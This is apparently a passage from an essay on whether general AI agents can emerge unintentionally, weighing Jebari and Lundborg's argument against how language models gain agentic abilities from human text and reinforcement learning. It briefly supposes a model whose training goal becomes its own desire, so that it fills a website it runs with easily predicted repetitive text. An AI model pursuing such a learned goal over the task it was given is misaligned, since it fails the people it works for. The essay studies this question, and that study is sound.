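That figure shouldn't be applied to the agents of 2026, because companies now use far more reinforcement learning, much of it on long tasks with tools. This training probably accounts for much of the agents' persistence and ability to recover from mistakes. People choose the tasks and decide what earns a reward, but they don't write the resulting plans or habits into the model. In Ngo's terms, people set up the optimiser, which then changes the policy.

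Jebari and Lundborg can therefore still say that no language model became a general agent by itself. Even the training text came from outside the model, written by people with very productive desires. A model that learns to continue a manager's emails has to learn something about how managers pursue their aims, whether or not it has aims of its own. Chess records contain very little information of this kind.

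Their account does worse at predicting what such training will produce. Models that work as agents normally try to do what they were asked. If the goal of training simply became the model's own desire, a language model in charge of a website might instead fill it with repetitive text, which is very easy to predict. So knowing that a system was trained on a narrow goal isn't enough to know what it will do or how widely it will be able to act.

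Jebari and Lundborg called their analysis "good news" because they thought it made limiting the creation of general agents realistic. That seems right for programs like AlphaZero, whose training task made it clear that they would only play board games. The analysis is much less reassuring for language models, because developers who wanted better text prediction produced most of what an agent needs, and other people supplied the rest with a short prompt and a simple program. This is much closer to the accidental emergence that Jebari and Lundborg thought unlikely than to the spontaneous kind they argued against.
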